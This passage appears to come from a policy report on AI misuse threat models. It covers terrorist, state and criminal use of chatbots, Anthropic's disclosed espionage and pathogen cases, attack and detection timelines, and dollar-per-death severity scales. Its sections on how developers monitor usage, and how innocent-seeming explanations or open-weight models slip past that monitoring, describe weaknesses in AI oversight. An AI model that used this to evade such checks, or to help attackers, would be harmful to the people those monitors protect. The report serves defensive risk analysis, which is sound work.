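Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram are relevant here because these people had already chosen violence. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a former commander told her that the group used AI for bomb-making, surveillance, planning attacks and help with guns. Former members told her that foreign Islamic State operatives had introduced the tools around 2023, along with laptops and paid subscriptions.

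The factions set up units to put fighters' questions to the chatbots, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. One former member recalled the group sending 200 fighters into an attack and losing 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

All of these uses improved something the group was already doing. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews fit his own research, which suggests that AI is a "force multiplier" and is less likely to lead to new kinds of weapon. The interviews support the critics, because members of a large, violent organisation with help from abroad and about two years of access to AI described asking for better bombs and raids.

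This is only modest support, however, because ordinary fighters might not have known about a secret weapons project, and people who have left a group may exaggerate or misremember. Juelich cautions that the study cannot establish whether AI made Boko Haram more effective, only that former members believed it did. Premium Times adds that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence linking the group to particular AI systems. The fighter who credited AI with smaller raids might have learned to make them smaller after losing 60 people.

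The AI companies could check some of the claims against their own records. Boko Haram reportedly used American and Chinese chatbots, and the study led to calls for the two countries to act against terrorist misuse (Chow 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). Without such cooperation, each company sees only part of what a group does.

Boko Haram also complicates the contrast between profit and ideology. Its insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years, about 2,000 a year, over many separate attacks. Modestly more effective raids could therefore kill many more people without any single catastrophe.

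### Scientists whose motives are unclear

The users in the five biological cases in Anthropic's report were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. It withheld their names and countries. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards limited the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a user wrote a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour, almost entirely with Opus 5.

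Pathogen research could lead to vaccines or to weapons, and the text of a conversation rarely reveals which the user wants. Anthropic argues that attackers who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because careful ones have an innocent explanation ready. Even an honest explanation can mislead. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science, but their work was ultimately for weapons. In a state programme, then, the people who intend to build weapons may never use the chatbot themselves.

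Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want its models badly enough to get around its restrictions, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

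None of the five cases involves the malicious but average person in Amodei's argument. This is weak evidence that such people are rare, because Anthropic picked the cases to show how hard it is to judge a scientist's purpose, and its safeguards aim to block novices who ask about known biological weapons. A count of those blocked requests would be much better evidence of how many people are interested in such weapons, though it would include students, novelists and people testing the safeguards.

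### States and attackers with mixed motives

Spies fit neither category. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, that used AI at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine. The group wanted information such as military drone designs. A spy agency doesn't weigh its costs against a sale price, but its staff is limited, and cheaper operations let it pursue lower-priority targets. It should therefore run more operations as costs fall, much as a criminal would, though it may accept almost any expense to reach a strategic target.

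Hacktivists, who break into computers for political reasons, don't seek money, but they do respond to the money and effort an attack takes. One French-speaking person, working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in Europe and got inside at least 14. The attacker then built a searchable database for exposing people linked to a political movement. Like Amodei's attacker, this person was limited by ability rather than by whether the attacks would make money, but Anthropic describes a long series of break-ins and does not report any deaths.

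Other cases mix motives. Anthropic classifies a group in China as an espionage operation, yet two of its members were undergraduates and one was interviewing for a job at a security company. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies they had robbed. WannaCry was apparently a state's attempt to raise money, but it did far more damage than it could have earned.

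In Anthropic's cases of people developing conventional weapons, as in its biological cases, the users already had expertise. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The group had its hardware and aims before it had AI, so the model mainly replaced scarce labour. A threat model for such a group, like one for a state's nuclear programme, should estimate how much AI speeds up its work.

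Anthropic thinks intent is now the main difference between state operations and smaller criminal ones, because both have access to the same AI abilities. If so, an analyst can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was responsible. Motive would then matter more to a threat model but also be harder to observe.

### Evidence about attackers' choices

The criminal's calculation leads to a prediction that researchers could check. In the example, as the cost falls from $100 to $20, the average loss per attempt falls from about $182 to $63, because criminals start attacking poorer targets. If AI only made attacks on the usual victims more successful, the average would rise. Researchers could distinguish these two effects using victim surveys that recorded failed attempts and the size of each business. A fall in the price of hired labour on criminal markets would also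 suggest that AI was replacing it.

Failed and abandoned terrorist plots are more informative than successful attacks because there are more of them. Court records and interviews could show which weapons plotters considered, which they rejected and why. If many wanted a biological or chemical weapon but gave up because it was too difficult, that would support Amodei. If hardly any considered one, even among those who had AI, the critics would have the better case. Juelich's interviewees might be able to answer the same question about their commanders.

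Plots involving such weapons would still be few enough that a doubling could easily go unnoticed for several years. Suppose police uncover an average of two a year. By chance alone, they would uncover five or more in about 5% of years. If AI doubled the average to four, that would happen in only about 37% of years.

AI companies get evidence faster, and could publish how many users seek help with mass-casualty weapons, how many give up after a refusal, and how many come back with a better-disguised request. A large number of persistent novices would make Amodei's worry much more concrete. A small number would be reassuring only about people who use monitored models, because a company can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on their own computer.

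## How long attacks take and when they can be detected

Every attack goes through preparation, execution, spread of harm and recovery. The time available to detect it depends on how long each phase lasts, which varies greatly between biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

| Domain | Preparation | Execution | Spread of harm | Recovery | Best time to step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hours to weeks | Minutes to days | Days to months, until someone notices | Days to months | During the intrusion, or before the next one |
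| Biological | Months to years | Hours to days | Weeks to years, if the agent is contagious | Months to years | Preparation, then the first weeks of the outbreak |
| Chemical | Weeks to years | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, longer for some agents | Days to years | Preparation |
| Nuclear | Years | Seconds | Seconds to days, including fallout | Decades | Preparation |

The times are rough and describe typical attacks. Cyber attacks vary most.

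### How fast intruders move and how slowly victims notice

An intruder usually starts on an ordinary employee's computer and has to move from there to more valuable machines. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, found that in the fastest cases attackers began stealing data 72 minutes after they got in, four times as fast as a year earlier.

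Victims of cyber intrusions usually take days to notice them. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study of 661 cases, the median intruder went undetected for three days. In the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false pretences. Both kinds of intruder went undetected for a median of 122 days. Sophos' median may be lower because most of its cases involved firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, which probably attract fewer spies. Both medians leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true times are probably longer.

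Sophos also found that data theft typically happened about 79 hours after an attack began and less than two hours before the victim detected the attack. Defenders who detected attacks a few hours sooner might therefore have prevented many thefts. In some cases, however, the theft itself may have triggered the detection, leaving defenders nothing to notice earlier.

Mandiant reports that 14% of victims, and 44% of ransomware victims, first heard about the intrusion from the attacker, so they had no chance to step in. Criminals also divide the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing or locking the data. The median time between the break-in and the handoff to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Security staff who would once have had a working day to follow up a minor alert may now have almost no time.

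A password leak can sometimes give earlier warning of an attack. Among ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked beforehand, half had the leak in the 95 days before the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach report. A firm that watches for its own leaked passwords could change them before anyone uses them.

### Patching a flaw before attackers use it

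Sources disagree widely about how long defenders have to fix a software flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploitation as minus seven days, meaning that attackers strike, on average, a week before the patch exists. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the security company VulnCheck's median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. Sophos' median is 322 days after the patch.

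The three figures appear to measure different things. Mandiant and VulnCheck measure when attackers first used a flaw against anyone, and a few flaws that spies used long before publication can make a mean negative. Sophos measures how old a flaw was when criminals used it against a particular client. It could determine this in only 52 cases, two-thirds of which involved the same flaw in one company's firewalls. All three figures can be right if skilled attackers use some flaws before a patch exists, and ordinary criminals keep using them for a year against firms that never installed the patch.

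Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that attackers' use of AI is shrinking the time defenders have to respond from months to hours. VulnCheck's median of 80 days suggests this is not yet true of most flaws. Garrity also counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier periods. Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help. These counts will rise, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces months later.

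A software company can send a patch to the whole world in a day, but owners install it much more slowly. Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38%. Qualys, a security company that supplied data to Verizon, looked at individual copies of vulnerable software instead. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% were still unfixed 28 days after the flaw joined the list, and 9% had no near-term prospect of repair.

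In Qualys' data, the median time from detecting a vulnerable copy to fixing it stayed at nine days, while the number of copies rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. AI could add to this workload even if attackers never use it, because every flaw that an AI system finds for defenders also needs a patch. For the most dangerous flaws, a 2026 US government directive recommends patching within as little as three days.

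### Two intrusions with dates

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

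Anthropic investigated the campaign for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it went unnoticed. It does say that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Thousands of requests at several a second do not look like a person typing, so the automation that made the campaign efficient may also have made it easier to notice. Anthropic then improved its detection tools and added the pattern to its other safeguards. This would have made it harder for other spies to use Claude in the same way, but some organisations had already lost data.

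In a second, longer case, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromise about 400 million records, according to research by the security company Check Point cited in The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. The article gives no detection date. Stopping the attacker in January would not have recovered any records already copied.

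### From infection to vaccine

A biological attack takes a long time to prepare because of the materials and skill it needs. After a successful attack, the first victims initially feel well. Ebola, for instance, can take up to 21 days to cause symptoms, which at first resemble those of many other diseases. The AI leaders interviewed by Axios most feared a pathogen that spreads before health authorities recognise it.

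In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) describes one attempt to recognize an outbreak early. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual and advised waiting. The check depended on Cambodian hospitals having records to compare.

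Even after health authorities recognise an outbreak, a vaccine takes months. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The target "is not yet achievable in many areas", according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026).

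A natural outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how long the steps in a vaccine response can take. Officials declared the outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, in May 2026. Scientists at Oxford University took a vaccine from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks, and the Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, according to Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026). The first of 50 healthy volunteers received the vaccine on 24 July, according to Techno-Science's *Un premier vaccin contre l'Ebola Bundibugyo entre en essai chez l'humain* (2026).

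The vaccine first reached people at risk in Congo on 30 November, and only in a trial, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). That was at least 183 days after the declaration. By then, confirmed cases had risen from 2,905 on 22 July to more than 12,100, and about 6,000 people had died. Researchers had begun testing an existing Ebola vaccine in October, hoping it would also work against Bundibugyo. The World Health Organization expected results to take several months, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*.

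The Congolese outbreak was unusually hard to contain. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes a remote region where violence has affected health workers and new cases keep appearing among people nobody was monitoring. A rich city would probably trace contacts better, though its residents also travel more.

Preparation can greatly shorten the wait. When Uganda confirmed an outbreak of another Ebola virus in January 2025, researchers had a vaccine trial ready in four days, according to Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda*. They had written the plan and trained the teams during an outbreak in 2022, and the doses were already in the country. But doses have to match the virus, so an attack with an unfamiliar pathogen would probably resemble Congo's outbreak more than Uganda's.

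A vaccine is also much slower to test and deliver than a patch. Engineers can test a patch on spare computers, send it to every copy of a program at once and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Doctors have to test a vaccine on people, wait for their immune systems to respond and then inject each recipient. A firm can usually replace computers it loses, but deaths from a disease are permanent. Cyber repairs have limits too, since they cannot undo the theft of records, and Mandiant finds that ransomware groups now deliberately destroy backups.

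### Immediate harm from chemical and nuclear attacks

A nerve agent released in a subway carriage is obvious without a surveillance system because victims collapse within minutes. Rescuers have little time to move people away and give antidotes. Mustard gas burns, by contrast, appear hours later. In both cases, the harm is largely determined once people have been exposed, so the main chance to prevent it comes earlier, when the attackers are buying materials and making the agent.

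An attack can also alert police to the risk of another. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and police did not stop the cult in the almost nine months between the attacks. A long detection window helps only if investigators connect the evidence to the right people.

Nuclear attacks take the longest to prepare, and the preparation is the easiest to inspect because enrichment plants and reactors are large and international inspectors visit many of them. Arms-control experts use "breakout time" for how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted this to be at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. CrowdStrike uses the same term for the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to others, which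 averaged 29 minutes. Secret facilities and expelled inspectors can shorten the time available to detect and respond to nuclear preparations. After an explosion, governments can only rescue survivors, shelter people from fallout and rebuild.

### Learning from attempts and stopping a single plot

These timelines affect how an AI developer can use its records of how people use a model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to attack 100 firms, and the developer has a 5% chance of noticing each attack. The developer will probably notice one by about the fourteenth attack, and has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one of the 100. It can then ban the account and search for others that behave similarly, which makes the remaining firms safer, although some have already been harmed. If an attacker needs only one success to cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance of noticing the attack is almost no protection,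 and what the developer learns afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

A long preparation also gives developers more chances to detect a plot. If a plot to make a biological weapon takes 200 conversations with a chatbot over six months, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If a better model answered the same questions in 100 conversations, the chance would drop to 63%, so a more capable model can shorten the detection window as well as help the attacker. Both figures assume that each conversation's chance of raising an alarm is independent of the others, but an innocent explanation that satisfies the developer once may do so every time.

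Stopping a plot while it is being prepared also means acting on weaker evidence. A developer that sees an account break into a company's network knows something is wrong, whereas a question about growing a virus usually comes from a student or a researcher. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about biology and ten of them are planning an attack. A monitor that flags 90% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else will flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Investigators would need other evidence to identify the plotters.

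Panjabi looks for warning signs at the point where a digital plan becomes physical. One trigger he proposes is someone ordering a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or running it through an automated laboratory. He wants governments to agree in advance how they will respond to each trigger, as his team did for bird flu. He deliberately leaves out a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question. An order for DNA is much rarer than a question and much harder to explain as innocent, but it leaves less time to act.

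Two of his other triggers are evidence that people without advanced expertise have used AI to overcome experimental problems and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Neither would reveal a particular plot, but both would give governments reason to strengthen checks before one succeeded. Uplift trials could provide this evidence before any attack.

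### Fast worms and slow spies

Worms and espionage do not fit the usual contrast between cyber attacks, which defenders can learn from, and rare catastrophes, which they must prevent. WannaCry spread around the world within hours, so even the three-day deadline in the US directive would have been far too slow once the spread began. A developer that noticed on the day of release that one of its models was helping to write such a worm could do little except advise. As with a pathogen, the best time to step in is during preparation, when the attacker is still looking for a flaw or defenders can still install the patch. Confirmed Ebola cases in Congo, by contrast, took about two months to double between July and November. Doctors may therefore have more time than network engineers to slow an outbreak that has already started, even though a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a patch.

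Spying, by contrast, lengthens the time before detection. Mandiant investigated intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continued access to a network, and found that they lasted 393 days on average. The attackers put it on equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor. Defenders cannot learn from these intrusions until someone finds one, and even then investigators often cannot tell how the spies got in or what they took. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, which would cover the last 23% of an intrusion of average length.

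Espionage is therefore closer to a secret weapons programme than to phishing in how long it can stay hidden. Stopping it late still has some value, because spies keep stealing for as long as they have access. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days. Similarly, an AI developer that deletes its records of conversations after a month will struggle to reconstruct a year-long campaign or to recognise the next one.

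## Measuring deaths and dollars on one severity scale

To compare a wave of fraud with a pandemic, a developer has to decide how many dollars of loss are as bad as one death. Few people state such a figure openly, but several laws and company policies define a catastrophe as either a certain number of deaths or a certain dollar loss. Dividing the dollar loss by the number of deaths gives an implied dollar value for one life.

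### Existing definitions of a catastrophe

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent implies a value of $20 million per person killed or seriously injured ($1 billion ÷ 50).

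The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two limits as California's SB 53. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Both states started with a limit of 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 and the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which covers New York's original bill. The dollar limit stayed at $1 billion, so lowering the other limit to 50 people doubled the implied value per person from $10 million to $20 million.

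AI companies had much larger events in mind. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" in nearly the same terms but counts grave injuries along with deaths. Equating the human and financial thresholds most naturally gives $100 million per person, though the plurals allow anything from about $11 million (9,000 deaths and $100 billion) to $900 million (1,000 deaths and $900 billion).

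*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by MIT researchers, uses a third scale. In three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, and they saw each other's reasons before revising their ratings. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, which implies a value of $100,000 per life.

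Anterola and colleagues attribute $67.9 billion in yearly cyber harm to public access to a capable model. The last column of the table converts that figure into deaths at each price per death.

| Scale | People | Money | Implied price per person | Deaths equivalent to $67.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | 3,400 |
| Earlier drafts of both | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | 6,800 |
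| Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | 680 |
| Expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | 680,000 |

Anyone who uses such a scale to compare two attacks accepts the dollar value it implies for a death. Nobody who wrote these definitions claimed to be setting that value. Legislators may have wanted one limit that would catch a poison attack and another that would catch an attack on a power grid, and chosen a round number for each.

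The dollar value the survey implies for a life also changes from tier to tier. Its "substantial" tier ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. Its "severe" tier ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. A life is therefore worth a hundredth as much at the top of the severe tier as at the bottom. As one of the experts pointed out, the scale also skips losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a worm that cost $50 billion would not fit in any tier.

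Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave, on average, a 21% chance that "weapons and cyberattacks", which the survey treats as one risk, would cause a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, or $2.5 trillion over five years, AI would have to add only 4% to cause $100 billion in losses. An expert could therefore give a high probability while expecting no mass-casualty attack. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below their 10% reference line.

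Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These estimates are low partly because the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, which is 16 million times the threshold of 50 deaths in SB 53.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 for a measure that cuts their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and often infer it from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. It reflects what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

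In recent years, the US Department of Transportation has valued each prevented death at between $13 million and $14 million when judging whether safety rules are worth their cost. At $13 million per life, $1 billion is equivalent to about 77 deaths, which is between the 50 in the current state laws and the 100 in their drafts. The laws are therefore roughly consistent with ordinary safety regulation, but the survey is not, because a million deaths would be equivalent to $13 trillion, 130 times its financial limit.

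Suppose the rare attack in the earlier example, with an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, used a pathogen. At the transport department's price per life, that harm is $13 billion, about a fifth of the $67.9 billion from cyber attacks. At $100 million per life it is $100 billion, and at $100,000 it is $0.1 billion. The pathogen is the larger problem if the price is above about $68 million per life.

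The choice between $13 million and $20 million makes little difference, because experts' estimates of the chance of success could easily be off by a factor of ten. Using the survey's price would be a more serious mistake, because it would hide nearly all of the biological risk.

Anterola and colleagues cite the department's guidance as a way to convert between cyber and biological harm. They prefer to count biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid setting a dollar value that others could dispute. Anyone dividing a budget between the two domains would still need a conversion.

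The transport department's figure suits small risks spread over many people, such as those of driving. It is less useful for estimating what a society would pay to avoid losing a million people together. Poorer people also pay less for safety because they have less to spend. Adjusting the figure for each country's income would make the same epidemic count as less severe in Congo than in the United States, so a scale for worldwide harm probably needs to assign every life the same dollar value.

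### One incident or one year

The state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act set their harm limits for a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from a year of cyberattacks, so each method misses threats that the other would include.

| Threat | Expected harm a year | Harm from one incident | Over $1 billion a year? | Over $1 billion in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra phishing with a public model | $19.2 billion | $10,000 | Yes | No |
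| Worms, on the record of 2009–2025 | Under $1 billion | Up to about $10 billion | No | Yes |
| The invented catastrophic plot | $100 million | $1 trillion | No | Yes |

Only two of the ten attack types in Anterola and colleagues' calculation cost more than $1 billion per success, and together they contribute about $0.01 billion of the $67.9 billion a year. With the calculation's inputs, AI would add one attack of either type about every 380 years. A model could therefore add $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime without coming near the legal definition of a catastrophe.

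Neither law defines "incident", so it is also unclear what counts as one. If a single AI agent defrauded 100,000 people of $10,000 each over a weekend, the losses would total $1 billion. A prosecutor could count that as one incident, and the developer could count it as 100,000.

Both laws also count a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon if a model gave expert-level assistance to the people who made or released it, but they count a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that used AI to write a worm and then released it themselves could cause $10 billion in damage without meeting this definition. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 might not meet it either, because people approved the important steps even though Claude did most of the work.

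The dollar threshold counts damage to property and loss of property. Both laws include intangible property, and New York's excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. Lost sales, which make up most of the academic estimate of NotPetya's cost, are harder to classify because a court might not regard them as lost property.

The definitions also determine what data governments will collect. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers and the public report. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and theft of a model that leads to injury. The list does not include ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help, so the summaries will contain little information about the losses that dominate cyber estimates.

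### Whether rare disasters deserve extra weight

On a scale of expected harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Many people think the small chance of a million deaths is worse, for several reasons.

One argument for giving large disasters extra weight is that they can overwhelm the services that normally limit harm. Suppose a region has 1,000 intensive-care beds, and an infection kills 20% of patients who get a bed and 60% of those who don't. If 10,000 patients arrive in ten separate waves of 1,000, about 2,000 die. If they all arrive together, about 5,600 die, nearly three times as many. This is a strong reason to expect more deaths from a large attack, so it should raise the estimate of severity. An analyst who raised the estimate and then added extra weight for the same reason would count the effect twice.

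Another reason to give the largest losses extra weight is that they may be irreversible. A country can absorb a steady loss from fraud, learn from it and recover the money in later years, but it may not recover from an event that destroys its government or kills a large part of its population. A worm that cost $10 billion did not threaten any country's survival, and neither would most chemical attacks, so this reason does not apply to them.

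The argument from later generations concerns the most extreme cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99% of humanity, and a war that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all the lives that might follow. Someone who accepts this should care a great deal about even a tiny chance of extinction. But the argument gives no reason to treat an epidemic that kills a million people as worse than a million separate deaths, unless the epidemic makes a much larger disaster more likely. Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy that the worst catastrophes could be significantly worse than the thousands of deaths in its definition, but did not say how to weigh them.

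The main objection to giving disaster deaths extra weight is that it leads to more deaths overall. Suppose a safety budget could prevent either 100 deaths a year from scattered attacks or 50 expected deaths a year from rare disasters. Anyone who counts a disaster death as more than twice as bad will choose the second, and on average 50 more people will die each year. The families of people killed in scattered attacks could fairly ask why those deaths counted for less.

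Extra weight also magnifies the least certain number in the calculation. For the hypothetical plot, a weight of ten would turn a disagreement over $1 billion a year into one over $10 billion, and the ranking may then depend mostly on who imagined the worst event.

### Frequency and severity on one chart

Regulators of dangerous industries often plot the expected frequency of accidents of at least a given size, rather than use a single total, and draw a line that the plot must stay below. Engineers call the plot a frequency–severity curve, or an F–N curve when it shows the frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths.

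The slope of the line shows how much extra weight a regulator gives to disasters. On a neutral line, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have been stricter, requiring it to be a hundred times rarer. They allow accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 happens to use the same number of people.

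These limits apply to individual sites, so a regulator could not simply copy them for an AI model with users all over the world. Extending the British limit along a neutral line would make a million deaths tolerable only once in 100 million years. Natural pandemics have killed that many people several times in little more than a century, so a limit for AI would have to apply to the risk that a model adds.

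A curve also connects harm per incident with harm per year, because each point on it shows a severity and the yearly frequency of attacks at least that severe. The area under the curve is the expected yearly harm. For example, an attack that kills three people counts at three levels (at least one death, at least two and at least three), so it adds three deaths to the total.

Anterola and colleagues do not draw such a curve, but their inputs are enough to calculate one for cyber attacks.

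| Loss of at least | Successful attacks a year without AI | Extra successful attacks with a public model |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10.5 million | 2.4 million |
| $250,000 | 478,000 | 79,500 |
| $4 million | 38,100 | 4,500 |
| $50 million | 577 | 1.6 |
| $500 million | 77 | 0.4 |
| $3 billion | 7 | 0.003 |

On these figures, AI increases the number of small attacks by more than a fifth and hardly changes the number of very large ones. The last row is doubtful, however, because seven attacks a year that each cost at least $3 billion would be far more than anyone has recorded. The calculation also assigns the same loss to every attack of a given type, although a few ransomware attacks cost hundreds of times the average.

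In Halstead and Righetti's pilot survey, cybersecurity experts' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm rose by about 29 percentage points with the hypothetical AI capability. That is more than a thousand times the increase that Anterola and colleagues' inputs imply for losses of that size. A curve would show that almost all of this disagreement is about the largest attacks, which a single yearly total would hide.

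### Harms that fit neither unit

Some of the worst effects of an attack involve neither deaths nor a clear financial loss. If a spy copies the design of a military drone, the owner still has the design, and the damage may come years later in a war. GovAI's $500 billion estimate leaves out such harm, so Anterola and colleagues' totals do too. State espionage therefore looks much less important on a dollar scale than it probably is.

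Analysts can put a dollar value on some of the harm from lost trust and stolen designs. If ten million people stopped using online banking after a wave of fraud and each lost $50 worth of time a year, the loss of trust would cost $500 million a year. Analysts can value a stolen design by what it cost to develop, or by how long the thief would have needed to develop it alone. These methods don't measure the harm if people stop believing official warnings, which could make the next epidemic deadlier.

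Saeri and colleagues described this kind of harm instead of putting a price on it. The top tier of their scale includes the collapse of democracy worldwide, alongside a million deaths and $100 billion. They concede that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Descriptions allow the scale to include such harms, but an analyst cannot add them up.

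Even losses measured in dollars can be hard to compare. A criminal who steals $10,000 gains what the victim loses, whereas a worm that wipes $10,000 worth of computers leaves nobody better off. Many economists would therefore count the theft as a smaller loss to society. Someone who gives no weight to a criminal's gains would count both losses in full, as estimates of cybercrime generally do. An expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey raised a similar problem about jobs. If a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the $100 billion total would reach the survey's catastrophic tier, even in a future that was good for most people.

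### What a workable scale would need

A common scale would need to state one dollar value per life and use it at every level of harm. The transport department's figure is a reasonable starting point. Testing a range such as $10 million to $20 million would show whether the ranking of threats depends on the value chosen. Serious injuries would need their own value. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 serious injuries are equivalent to five deaths, but SB 53 counts them the same as 50 deaths.

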